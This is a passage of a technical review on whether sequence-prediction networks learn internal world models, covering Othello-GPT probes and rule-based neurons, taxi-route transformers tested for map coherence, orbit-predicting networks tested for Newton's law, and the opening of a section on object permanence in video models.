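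Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how active the neuron would be. Trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves well when Singh and colleagues replaced these neurons with the trees' output, but much worse when they removed the neurons.

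Singh and colleagues also removed only the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes a particular move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability dropped below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that diagonal made it legal, against 8% where a different line did. The neurons thus do what their trees describe, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in the other 66% of positions, so something else must also support it. They add that more than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a short tree, and that other researchers have found circuits that don't follow rules of this kind but carry changes of ownership from move to move.

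Most of this evidence is compatible with a world model, because the questions in the trees are about the board. A neuron can respond to one square being empty, the next being "yours" and the one beyond being "mine" only if the network has already worked out the state of those squares. Singh and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the true board in the trees' input with the board they had read from the network's activations. The early layers work out the board, and layers 5 and 6 apply rules to it. Those rules are local because Othello's legality rule is local, and an ordinary computer program would also check the lines around each square one at a time.

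The objection is stronger against the way the network works out the colours, where its rules are guesses that other rules must correct. Still, the architecture leaves few alternatives, as a reader of Lin and colleagues' post explained in the comments. At any layer, the network can use only what earlier layers have computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 29 is complete at layer 5, the network can use it to compute the board after move 30 at layer 6 at the earliest, and the board after move 31 at layer 7. A network with eight layers cannot apply up to 60 rounds of flips in order, so it has to work from partly finished boards.

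Another reader compared this to a circuit that adds two numbers in parallel, where each part performs one trivial check and nothing looks like the method taught at school. On this view, the network has an algorithm if a short description generates its whole list of rules, for example one rule repeated for every square and direction. This would be a useful test, but no one seems to have run it. The network's encoding of the board, at least, has some of this regularity. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats squares and colours as separate concepts that combine, instead of training an unrelated probe for every square. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe of this type, with 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour. It scored 99.2%, while independent linear probes scored 99.4% with almost twice as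 many parameters.

A board representation and local rules are therefore compatible. "Bag of heuristics" describes the network's method, and "world model" describes the result it has computed by the middle layers. The two accounts differ only on reliability. A board assembled from rules that usually hold should occasionally be wrong in unusual positions, whereas a board computed by a general method should not have those errors.

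### When the network breaks the rules

Othello-GPT makes more mistakes than the 0.01% figure suggests, because that figure covers only the network's top prediction. Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 complete games, drawing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities, so unlikely moves sometimes came up. Of these games, 885 were legal throughout, which works out at roughly one illegal move in 500. They also added up the probability that the network gave to illegal moves over a game, which came to 7.1% by move 58. This is lower than the 11.5% of games with an illegal move, at least partly because the sum leaves out each game after its first illegal move.

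Lin and colleagues suggested checking whether the network's errors come from rare positions that its rules handle badly. Finding this would support their account of how the network computes the colours. The existing error counts fit that account, but would also fit a general method that the network has learned imperfectly.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether the activations show that a move was illegal. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained a linear probe on the activations at that move. Given one legal and one illegal move chosen at random, the probe scored the illegal one as more likely to be illegal 94% of the time. A second probe sorted moves into four categories: legal, played on an occupied square, played on an empty square without trapping anything, and legal only for the opponent. It was right 78% of the time. It had the most trouble with occupied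 squares, even though that violation would be the easiest to spot from the move list. This suggests that the probe wasn't just detecting repeated moves, although a baseline computed from the move list alone would be a better test.

A method that needs no examples of illegal moves did less well. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. The shifts tend to be smaller after an illegal move, possibly because a move that traps no discs flips none, so less of the board changes. This method picked out the illegal move 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy rose to 75% when Cao and colleagues first converted the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The network's training data contained no illegal moves, and there is no evidence yet that the network uses the information these methods detect.

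### Other networks and other training games

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello records. With the full set of nearly 24 million random games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2 million games, the error rate was between 8% and 17%. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the results worse. Even with the full set, error rates rose to between 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

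Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. They obtained similarities between 0.69 and 0.97, which they present as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. This is hard to accept. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and then made illegal predictions about a quarter to a third of the time on random games, so they can't have represented the board accurately. Two models could also have similar activations simply because both encode the move number and the likely next moves. The study shows convincingly that more than one architecture can learn the skill, but the edits remain much better evidence for a board representation.

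Accuracy depends on the kind of game as well as the number of games. After training on 20,000 games each, with no earlier training on text, the seven models predicted illegal moves 5% to 18% of the time on championship games and 24% to 38% of the time on random games. Expert play is more predictable, so a model can often produce a legal move without tracking the board accurately. This may be why Li and colleagues had a higher error rate, at least 9.4%, when they read the board from a network they had trained on about 110,000 championship games. It may also be why networks trained on championship games can treat identical boards as different states.

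### Two sets of rules in one network

Large language models must handle many kinds of text, each with its own rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built a small version of this problem by training networks like Othello-GPT on mixtures of two games. One variant, NoMidFlip, follows the ordinary rules except that only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In another, DelFlank, players remove trapped discs, may move next to any disc of their own, and start from a different position. A third, Iago, is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares.

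Networks trained on a mixture of two games represented the board in largely the same way for both. Chawla and colleagues edited the represented board in one game using vectors from a probe trained on the other, and this worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on the same game. It worked even for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, whose probe vectors were only moderately similar.

The vectors for the same square and owner in Othello and Iago had a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. Applying a single rotation to all the vectors in a layer, which preserves the angles between them, raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even random vectors to 0.68, so 0.98 should be compared with that figure rather than with zero. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to activations from all layers, applied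 it to the activations for new Othello games, and let the network continue. At every layer but the last, the network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions were worse than uniform guessing. The network's representation of the board therefore depends on how the squares relate to one another and hardly at all on their names.

Mixing games also makes the board uncertain, which it isn't with a single game, because many openings are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. An ideal predictor would work out both boards and weight each one's legal moves by the probability of that game. The network came close to this. Its codes for the two games were almost identical on squares where the boards rarely differ and diverged on squares where they often do. At the last layer, the chance that a square would differ between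 the boards explained 95% of the variation in the distance between its two codes.

Chawla and colleagues traced how the network chooses between the games. The feed-forward part of layer 4 marks the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this information on. Before layer 5, a linear probe predicted which game was in progress no better than a probe that used only the list of moves. From layer 5 on, it came within about 10 percentage points of the correct probability. On ambiguous openings, 48% of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in only one game normally went to ordinary Othello moves. Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by pushing these components in one direction or the other. The same push through a different attention head in layer 5 had no effect.

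Random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Out of 20 million, about 19,500 would still be legal Othello games after five moves, about 19 after ten, and probably none much beyond twelve, so the network would gain almost nothing in training from tracking both boards on longer sequences. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, while the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. In effect, the network kept tracking the Othello board while its representation of the DelFlank board weakened. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the activations towards DelFlank at layer 2, the accuracy for that board rose to 77%, but the same push at layer 5 had almost no effect on the moves the network predicted.

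## Taxi routes in Manhattan: valid turns without a coherent map

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT encodes a board and uses it, but they don't show that it treats two games alike whenever they reach the same position. Researchers can test this property, called coherence, from a model's predictions alone. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of coherence and applies them mainly to transformers trained on taxi rides. There, the hidden world state is the taxi's position on a street map that the network never sees.

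### Three kinds of route

The map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each ride in the training data consists of a token for the origin, a token for the destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The turns are not labeled with the intersections they lead to.

Vafa and colleagues generated three training sets of routes. For the first, they computed the shortest route between the start and end points of each real taxi ride. For the second, they imitated traffic by randomly lengthening the streets to make 50 versions of the map, then computed the shortest routes on each. The third consists of random walks, which start anywhere and leave each intersection by a random exit.

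All three networks did well by the usual measures. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% accuracy for the network trained on shortest routes, 92% for the one trained on perturbed routes and 99% for the one trained on random walks, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

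### Same corner or different corner

Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by driving north and then east, the other by driving east and then north. Any legal way to continue the first ride is also legal for the second. The *compression* test checks whether the network's predictions reflect this. It samples 30 complete continuations of the first route, using only turns to which the network gives a probability above 1%. The pair passes only if every turn in those continuations also gets more than 1% when they follow the second route. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

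Now suppose a third taxi is at corner Q, one block east of P. From either corner, drivers can leave to the north or the east, and "north, north" is legal. A street leads west two blocks north of P but not two blocks north of Q, so "north, north, west" is legal only from P. The *distinction* test checks whether the network distinguishes between such corners. Its recall is the share of these distinguishing continuations that the network accepts from the corner where they are legal and rejects from the other. Its precision is the share of the network's distinctions that match the real map.

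Both tests derive from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in automata theory. It implies that two different states always differ in some legal continuation, but it doesn't specify how long that continuation must be. Looking one turn ahead can't separate P from Q. *World Modeling in Transformers* finds that Manhattan's intersections fall into only 104 groups with the same legal turns, or about 43 intersections per group. A network that tracked only the group would never make an illegal turn, but it wouldn't track which intersection in the group the taxi was at.

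The random-walk network scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared full continuations. The table shows the full scores and the share of routes or games that were valid when random legal moves sometimes replaced the network's choices.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 50% detours |
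|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Perturbed routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% | 99% |

A compression score of 0.50 sounds worse than it is because the test is strict. If each continuation has 50 turns, a pair of routes has 1,500 chances to fail, and a disagreement on about one turn in 2,200 would be enough to fail half of all pairs. The score also depends on the 1% threshold. At 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the network then accepted nearly everything. No threshold gave a perfect result, but the random-walk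 network came much closer than the other two, which did badly on distinction at every threshold.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and had the network generate 6,400 rides between random pairs of them. Their algorithm drew the real street wherever a turn was legal and added a new street, up to half a mile long, wherever one was illegal. It chose the new street that fit as many of the following turns as possible. The random-walk network's map contains streets labelled northwest that head east, and others that would have to be flyovers.

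As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and ran the same map-reconstruction algorithm. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors are not isolated mistakes on otherwise correct routes. The network could still have the right map but sometimes track its position on it incorrectly, because every later turn would then fit the wrong intersection.

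The detours show how an incoherent map affects navigation. Routes in the shortest-route data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of rides. The share of valid routes fell by about as much, from 99% to 69%, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk network's share of valid routes hardly fell until detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. At that rate, 74% of its routes were valid with random detours and 51% when Vafa and colleagues always forced the legal turn that the network ranked lowest.

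### The same contrast in Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had released, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. Both produced legal games when they chose every move themselves. The random-game network also passed every test almost perfectly. The championship network almost always failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and few of its games stayed legal when random legal moves replaced even a tenth of its own. When the legal moves it ranked lowest replaced the same share, 1% of its games stayed legal, against 99% for the random-game network.

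The 0.98 is mainly evidence about openings, because each board tested had to come up in at least two of 1,000 random games, which rarely happens after the first few moves. The continuations did run to the end of the game, though. The test is also harder on the championship network than it should be. In real games, the order of the moves carries information about the players. An ideal predictor would use that information, so it could give different predictions for two histories that reach the same board. The detours avoid this problem because they test only whether moves are legal, and the championship network failed those too.

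Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in chatbots of the time, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it judged further clues consistently for only 21% of such pairs. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, was consistent for 53%.

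### What varied data seem to do

Dataset size doesn't explain the gap. The random-walk set was the largest, with 4.7 billion tokens against 1.7 billion for perturbed routes and 0.12 billion for shortest routes. But the network trained on perturbed routes went through its data five times, so it processed more tokens in total than the random-walk network. It still did far worse, though both networks had 1.5 billion parameters.

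A more likely explanation is that routes chosen for a purpose hide most of the map. When a taxi always takes the shortest route, its path doesn't show whether the exits it skips exist. A network trained on such routes should give a missing street and a pointless turn the same probability, close to zero, so telling them apart wouldn't lower its loss. Random walks use every exit, so the loss falls if the network tracks which ones exist. They also bring the taxi to each corner by many different routes, whereas shortest routes include no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

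Training on random games doesn't always give the best results. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and found positions in which each of them made an illegal move. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, a network trained on 10 million random games made illegal moves in 67% of games, compared with 15% for a network trained on 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish and 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. When the networks in effect played against themselves, the order reversed, with 17% for random games, 19% for Stockfish games and 29% for human games. Game length may be part of the reason, because a network that imitates strong players can checkmate a random opponent before making many moves of its own. Dataset size also mattered, as a network trained on only 500,000 random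 games made illegal moves in 95% of games against the random opponent.

### Attempts to improve the map

Changing the prediction objective has helped only a little. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) kept the shortest-route data but trained networks to predict up to eight turns ahead and to match their own later activations. Compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14, and with 1% detours, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. Distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29, so some of the gain in treating routes alike came with more confusion between different places.

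The baseline is better for networks trained on random walks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained smaller networks for six passes through the data instead of one, with and without next-latent prediction. *World Modeling in Transformers* retested these networks with the original benchmark code. Compression was 0.52 with ordinary next-token training and 0.56 with next-latent prediction, compared with 0.52 for the 2024 network. Both scores for the smaller networks were lower than first reported. Under the harshest detours, they succeeded 78% and 79% of the time, compared with 63% for the 2024 network in the same retest. Most of the gain in handling detours therefore came with the smaller, longer-trained network, and next-latent prediction added about one percentage point.

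### A good map and a lost taxi

All these tests measure behaviour, so they can't distinguish a network with a wrong map from one that has a correct map but loses track of the taxi's position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* examines the activations of the 2024 random-walk network to find out which kind it is. The researchers averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection to get a direction in the residual stream for that intersection. On new rides, the closest direction identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

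The network also uses this information. In 200 test cases, the researchers subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual corner from the network's internal state and added the direction for another corner, from which a different turn led to the destination. The network chose the right turn for the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random corners. The network represents the streets as well. When the researchers inserted a corner and then fed the network a turn, the direction for the correct next corner strengthened the most in 77% of cases.

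More than 4,500 corners share about 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the signal for the true corner weakens, a similar direction for another corner can become more active, and the network then favours turns that are legal at that other corner. The network gives similar directions to corners with the same legal turns, so many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn. It also often recovers by using the positions it encoded a few turns earlier. The failures cluster late in long rides, when the taxi is still far from its destination. Points with at least 60 turns behind the taxi and 20 to go make up 0.1% of the points in ordinary random-walk rides. They make up 5.4% of the points in rides generated in the same way as those used to reconstruct the map, and account for 57% of the illegal turns.

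In all 146 pairs of routes, the activations encoded the correct shared corner after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, from under 5 turns away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The low score therefore reflected the network losing track during long continuations, after it had recognised that the two routes led to the same place.

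Losing track of its location may not fully explain the model's failures. When the researchers added the correct corner's direction after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under forced detours only from 63% to 72%. The edit was crude, since it acted on one layer with a fixed strength, so the remaining failures could be due to the edit's limits or to some other fault in the model.

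In the networks trained on shortest and perturbed routes, the same method reliably identified the position for only 13% and 17% of intersections. Moving the encoded position to a new corner produced the right turn in 27% and 32% of cases, compared with 82% to 87% for the three random-walk networks. A trained linear probe can still read the position from the shortest-route network with about 92% accuracy, but the network seems to make little use of it when choosing turns.

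## Planetary orbits: accurate positions without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Someone who knows the ellipse and the planet's timing along it can predict where the planet will be without knowing why it moves that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

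where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the sun's mass, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant. To predict an orbit with Newton's law, one starts from the planet's position and velocity, calculates the force, updates the velocity, moves the planet a short step and repeats. Both methods give the same positions, but Newton's law also explains tides and falling objects.

A network that predicts orbits could use either method or a mixture of shortcuts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a network and tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

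The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. Each sequence lists the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. The sun's mass, which ranged from half to five times that of our sun, is not in the data. It affects how fast the planets move, so a good predictor has to infer it from their motion.

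The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating the last position would score above 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this rule, and about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

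A learner that has seen only a few examples of a new task has to guess the rest. Its *inductive bias* is the kind of guess it tends to make. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned the hidden state would base its guesses on it. Their *inductive bias probe* tests this by fine-tuning the network (training it a little further) on many small artificial tasks.

The simplest case is a walk along a short line. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The network sees only the calls, and the hidden state is the pad the frog is on. The probe then works as follows:

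1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences ending on the same pad have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record which labels this copy gives to new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the answers. Two sequences that end on the same pad should get the same label from every copy, and two that end on different pads should often get different labels.

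The comparison gives a same-state score and a different-state score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always output 0 would get a perfect same-state score but fail on the different-state score. The taxi tests checked for the same two properties in the network's original predictions, while this probe checks for them in what the network learns next.

For orbits, the labels were random weighted sums of the planet's position, its velocity and the two masses. Vafa and colleagues compared the fine-tuned copies of the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received these quantities directly. The copies' predictions did not match the oracle's. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

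### Asking for the force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict force. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, but the network's predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. They ran this search on each of five samples of test points, which they call galaxies.

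| Source of the answers | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Network, galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \times \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Network, galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Network, galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Network, galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Network, galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

With the oracle's answers, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

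All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the changing formulas don't mean that it contains five laws of gravity. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. For masses this small, the formula for galaxy 2 is nearly constant, and the one for galaxy 4 jumps almost at random. The formulas look like attempts to fit answers that follow no simple rule.

The forces in the test were also proportional to each planet's mass, which the network could not know. The simulated planets do not pull on one another and barely move their sun, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. But this doesn't explain the failure. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removed its mass from the problem. In the larger test, they included two labelled points from every test orbit, which left only the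 distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion, and the search returned $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$.

Three chatbots from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when given an orbit and the force at ten of its points. Their training data must have covered Newton's law, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

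### Grouping positions by legal moves

The networks did well with two lily pads and worse as the number rose to five. The table gives the scores for five pads and for Othello, where the hidden state is the board. It compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that updates a running memory after each token.

| Network | Same pad | Different pads | Same board | Different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
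| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped inputs by which moves were legal next, because next-token training directly rewards knowing this. The three middle pads, for example, all allow the same moves. Consistent with this idea, the transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. On the pads, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five designs they tested showed this gap. When they fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, even the wrong boards the networks produced often had exactly the right legal moves. But boards with the same legal moves are probably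 also more alike in other ways, which could account for some of the gap.

These scores are compatible with the representation of the board that other researchers found and edited in Othello-GPT. Activations can encode the board accurately along with much other information, such as the order of the moves, and a network learning 100 arbitrary labels may use any of it. Prediction training helped with an ordinary question about the board, which was whether black or white had more discs. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer answered correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without pretraining.

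Vafa and colleagues state that networks with better probe scores also learned three such tasks better, and report unsigned correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. All three correlations are negative when recalculated from their published scores for the ten networks, so higher combined scores went with lower accuracy. The probe measures how networks extrapolate from a few arbitrary labels, but these results do not support using it to predict how well a network will learn useful tasks.

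### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Liu and colleagues made three changes in a simplified version of the task.

Liu and colleagues began with the output format. A network that receives coordinates as tokens has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token's starting vector with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. In small experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the remaining error, $1 - R^2$, grew with the number of bins $V$ as $V^{1.33}$ and shrank with the amount of data $D$ as $D^{-1.15}$. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same. Liu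 and colleagues avoided the problem by using plain numbers for the coordinates. The imprecise starting vectors cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the original network predicted positions very precisely and so must have had better information about them in its later layers.

With plain numbers, small errors also built up when the network predicted many steps ahead from its own outputs, until planets fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training. With a noise level of 0.1, networks using plain numbers predicted better than those using bins, whatever the amount of data.

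These two changes made the network's predictions accurate but did not give it a clear record of forces. That record depended on the third, a change in the number of past positions the network could see.

| Visible history | Force, $R^2$ of linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

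There is a simple reason why a short history favours forces. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then for small steps

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2 .$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. Fitting an ellipse to 100 noisy positions averages out the noise. The networks with the longer history predicted more accurately, so prediction training by itself favoured Kepler's method.

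The high score for forces is weaker evidence than it looks, because every sun in these simulations has the same mass. The force therefore depends only on the planet's current position, which is in the input, so the network could compute it without inferring anything hidden. In the original data, where the sun's mass varies, two positions would not be enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not test whether the networks use the force or the ellipse to make predictions.

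### Whether fine-tuning erases what it is meant to test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the original result to the test rather than the training. They repeated the orbit experiment but used a linear probe to predict the force from the network's activations, without fine-tuning the network. Across 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the network after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance.

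They attribute the damage partly to narrow data, because all the suns in their fine-tuning set had the same mass. This could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, but it does not explain the strange formulas, since Vafa and colleagues drew the suns' masses for that test from the same range as in pretraining.

The evidence that the network had learned Newton's law is also weak. The best formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term that depends on the distance and the sun's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies $1/r^2$ by both masses. For Venus, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The raw-position baseline is low because no weighted sum of coordinates gives a distance, but $1/r^2$ can be calculated directly from the positions in the input.

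A score near 0.9 may not require training. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched networks for a quantity that stays constant as a pendulum swings. In three networks trained on video of the pendulum, this quantity correlated at about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. In six untrained networks, the same search gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91. Bao's search allowed much more complicated formulas than a linear probe does, but an untrained network would still be a useful baseline for the orbit results.

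When the trained networks predicted ahead without new frames, the energy-like quantity drifted. Bao found that holding it constant reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three networks, while holding random quantities constant usually increased it. In one network, though, a few of the random constraints reduced the error more.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) also shows that fine-tuning can fail even when a network has a good internal map. Park trained networks on geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving their coordinates. A network trained on seven kinds of question had a map that was visible without a probe. Park then added 100 invented cities. After fine-tuning mainly on angles, the network could use the new cities in all seven kinds of question, but after fine-tuning mainly on distances,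 it could use them only for distances. Poor extrapolation after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent the underlying state.

### A missing state or a different one

Kepler's and Newton's methods need the same information. In a plane, the state of one planet takes five numbers. For Newton, these are two for position, two for velocity and one for the sun's mass. For Kepler, they are the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the time $T$ it takes to go round. Either set determines the other. If $a$ is half the length of the ellipse, the sun's pull per unit of the planet's mass is

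$$\frac{F}{m_1} = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{T^2 r^2}.$$

A network that recorded the ellipse and the timing would have all the hidden state needed to predict the planet's positions. To predict forces, it would still have to learn the formula for force, and a few labelled examples might not be enough. Such a network would probably fail the force test, so failing it does not show that the hidden state is missing.

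But nobody has shown that the original network works this way. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, which had different inputs and training. Similar states usually produce similar ellipses, so a network that relied on ellipses should not give very different answers for orbits in similar states. But the original network did after fine-tuning. It may have used shortcuts that work only for prediction, or fine-tuning may have disrupted a better record of the state.

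A network trained to predict can also fail to represent a hidden fact that it could infer from the data. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied sequences with a hidden coefficient that could be inferred from the relationship between successive values. Tracking the coefficient would have lowered the next-token loss by only about 0.3%, and no probe could find it in a network trained on that loss alone. It appeared once Vakalis also trained the network to predict it directly. The sun's mass matters far more for predicting orbits, so prediction training favors representing it much more strongly.

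Reading the sun's mass from the activations would not show how the network uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They kept the encoded state perfect but added errors to the rule that updates it. Probes still scored a perfect 1, but control of the pole got worse. A more direct test for the orbit network would be to increase the sun's encoded mass and check whether the predicted planets speed up by the right amount. None of the three orbit studies reports such an intervention.

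## Video: what models keep of an object that goes out of sight

The orbit data gave every planet's position at every step, but in video an object can pass behind a screen, go into a box or leave the frame. *Object permanence* is the principle that objects do not appear from nothing or vanish, and that they continue to exist while out of sight. To predict video in line with this principle, a network must keep a record of the hidden object or look it up in earlier frames.

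Psychologists cannot ask an infant whether a ball still exists behind a screen, so they use a *violation-of-expectation* test. They show infants two nearly identical scenes, one possible and one impossible, and measure how long the infants look at each. In the impossible scene, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. If the infants look longer at that scene, this suggests that they expected something else. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which infants passed such tests from about 3.5 months.

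### V-JEPA and the benchmarks

For a network, prediction error can replace looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues ran the test on V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns patches of video into features, and a predictor, which estimates the features of masked patches from the visible ones. The masks usually cover large blocks of the picture for the whole clip.

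At test time, V-JEPA receives a few frames and predicts the features of the frames that follow. Its error, which Garrido and colleagues call surprise, is

$$S = \lVert\, p(f(\text{past frames})) - g(\text{future frames}) \,\rVert_1 ,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $p$ the predictor and $g$ a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the true features. The double bars stand for the total size of the differences. The network gets a pair of clips right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

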